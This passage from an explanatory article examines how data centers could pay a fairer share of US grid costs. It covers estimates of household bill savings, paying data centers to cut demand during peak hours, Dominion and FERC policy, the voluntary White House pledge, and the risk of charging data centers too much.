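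Grid Strategies announced the totals without saying how many years they cover, which makes a large difference to the effect on bills. If households received 47% of the extra $35 billion, the same as their share of transmission charges in the Cornell study, the average saving across roughly 140 million US households would be:

| Period | Extra payments by data centers per year | Saving per household per year |
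|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $7 billion | $24 |
| 10 years | $3.5 billion | $12 |
| 20 years | $1.75 billion | $6 |

The estimate also depends on how many data centers open. If fewer open than Grid Strategies expects, they will pay less in total but will also need fewer new lines.

Unlike direct assignment, this approach does not require regulators to trace every substation and line to a particular customer. It could also reduce what households in other states pay for regional lines, which Virginia cannot do alone. But it would not lower wholesale prices, and it would probably not apply to most of Texas, where the state regulates transmission charges. State commissions would probably still decide how much of each utility's credit reached households.

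Data centers would pay about $20 billion under current policy, so the bill would multiply their payments by 2.75. If they now pay 38% of the cost of the new transmission they cause, as Feng and You found, the same increase would bring their share to about 104% of that cost. The two studies cover different costs and periods, so the closeness to 100% may be a coincidence. For example, the comparison doesn't hold if the $20 billion includes payments toward older lines.

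### Cutting demand for 22 hours a year

Data centers could also lower grid costs by cutting their demand for short periods. Feng and You estimate that doing so for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time, could reduce the need for upgrades. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would use 2,200 fewer megawatt-hours from the grid if it disconnected completely for those hours.

If this let a utility avoid a $40 million upgrade, customers would save $4.8 million in the first year, at the 12% first-year rate used for the hypothetical line. That is about $2,200 for each megawatt-hour the data center gave up. The average oil-fired unit costs $356 per megawatt-hour to run, so paying a data center to use its own generators could be much cheaper than building the upgrade.

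The saving depends on the utility being able to rely on the data center to cut its demand. If the operator could refuse, engineers would still have to plan for the full 100 megawatts. The arrangement would need a binding contract, advance notice, and either penalties for failing to respond or equipment that lets the utility disconnect the site. The operator would have to pause some of its computing, move it to another region, or run batteries or generators. Many sites have diesel generators, but WRI reports that these emit 200 to 600 times more nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, than gas plants do.

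A data center that cut its demand at the busiest times would still need its own connection, so the savings would come from avoiding larger upgrades elsewhere on the network. Flexible demand would therefore complement direct assignment, which deals mainly with connections.

Data from Virginia give some reason for optimism. Dominion's local distribution network ran at 41% of capacity over a year but at nearly 80% during local peaks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing*. The typical transmission facility ran at about 33%. Dominion warns that not all of the unused capacity is available, because the network has to be ready for peaks and equipment failures.

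In northern Virginia, 22 hours may be far too few. In 2026 Dominion's zone had 172 warnings that ordinary measures might not be enough if a piece of equipment failed, up from eight in 2023. The warnings lasted 2,530 hours in total, though some may have overlapped, and were concentrated in the two counties with the most data center activity. They don't mean that equipment was overloaded, but a data center there might have to respond far more often than one in a less crowded area.

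The rules for flexible customers are also unsettled. FERC's June orders proposed new transmission services for large users that can reduce their demand, according to the Nicholas Institute's *FERC Orders Support Pathways for Flexible Interconnection, Says Duke University Expert* (2026). But in October, FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan, partly because it appeared discriminatory, Howland reported.

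### The White House pledge

In March 2026 the White House announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies promised to cover the cost of the power their data centers use. The pledge is voluntary, and regulators cannot enforce it. Companies can also dispute which costs are their own. A company could promise to pay for its power and still argue, as some did in Virginia, against a mandatory charge for its connection.

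The pledge can still influence a regulator's decision. Duke has also committed to it, and North Carolina regulators cited that commitment in September when they rejected its request to build a gas turbine. According to DiGangi (2026), in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*, they found that Duke had not shown to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers. Without that information, nobody could judge whether data centers were paying for the plant.

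### The risk of charging too much

If data centers pay for everything built for them on top of their ordinary charges, the cost shift could run the other way.

Suppose a data center pays the full $34 million for its connection. The utility then spends another $34 million on substations for new suburbs and shares that cost among all customers. If data centers make up a quarter of peak demand, they pay $8.5 million toward the suburban substations, while households pay nothing toward the data center's connection. To avoid this, the utility could also charge the suburbs' developers directly, or give data centers credit for some of their ordinary charges.

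Virginia's method gives such a credit, but too large a credit creates the opposite problem. In the earlier example, the credit subtracts four years of charges, so the data center's first four years of payments effectively go toward its own connection and don't help other customers pay for the older grid. The commission recognized this problem and asked for an "acceptable and symmetrical approach" to assigning these costs.

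The industry also disputes that there is a large shortfall to correct. E3 (2026) repeats its view that large users have historically covered the cost of serving them. That view conflicts with Dominion's own study of its rate classes, at least for transmission. But E3 also says any benefit to other customers depends on whether regulators assign large users their share of costs.

New rules can also affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides Dominion’s Rates and Profits Go Up* notes that other large customers can meet Virginia's 25-megawatt threshold, although long-standing ones such as the Newport News shipyard are exempt from some of the terms. It also warns that political pressure always favors homeowners over businesses when cost shares are reviewed. Households do have more votes, but Dominion earned a much higher return from its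 other large customers, which suggests that a fairer split could help some businesses too.

Some developers worry more about the utilities' power over them. PowerHouse Hillwood, a data center developer, complained to FERC that the security agreements Exelon's utilities use vary and reflect the utilities' monopoly power, according to Utility Dive. FERC has rules to prevent utilities from treating power plant developers unfairly when they connect to the grid, but does not yet have similar rules for large customers. A standard agreement would make it easier to compare terms and harder for a utility to demand more security than its costs justify.
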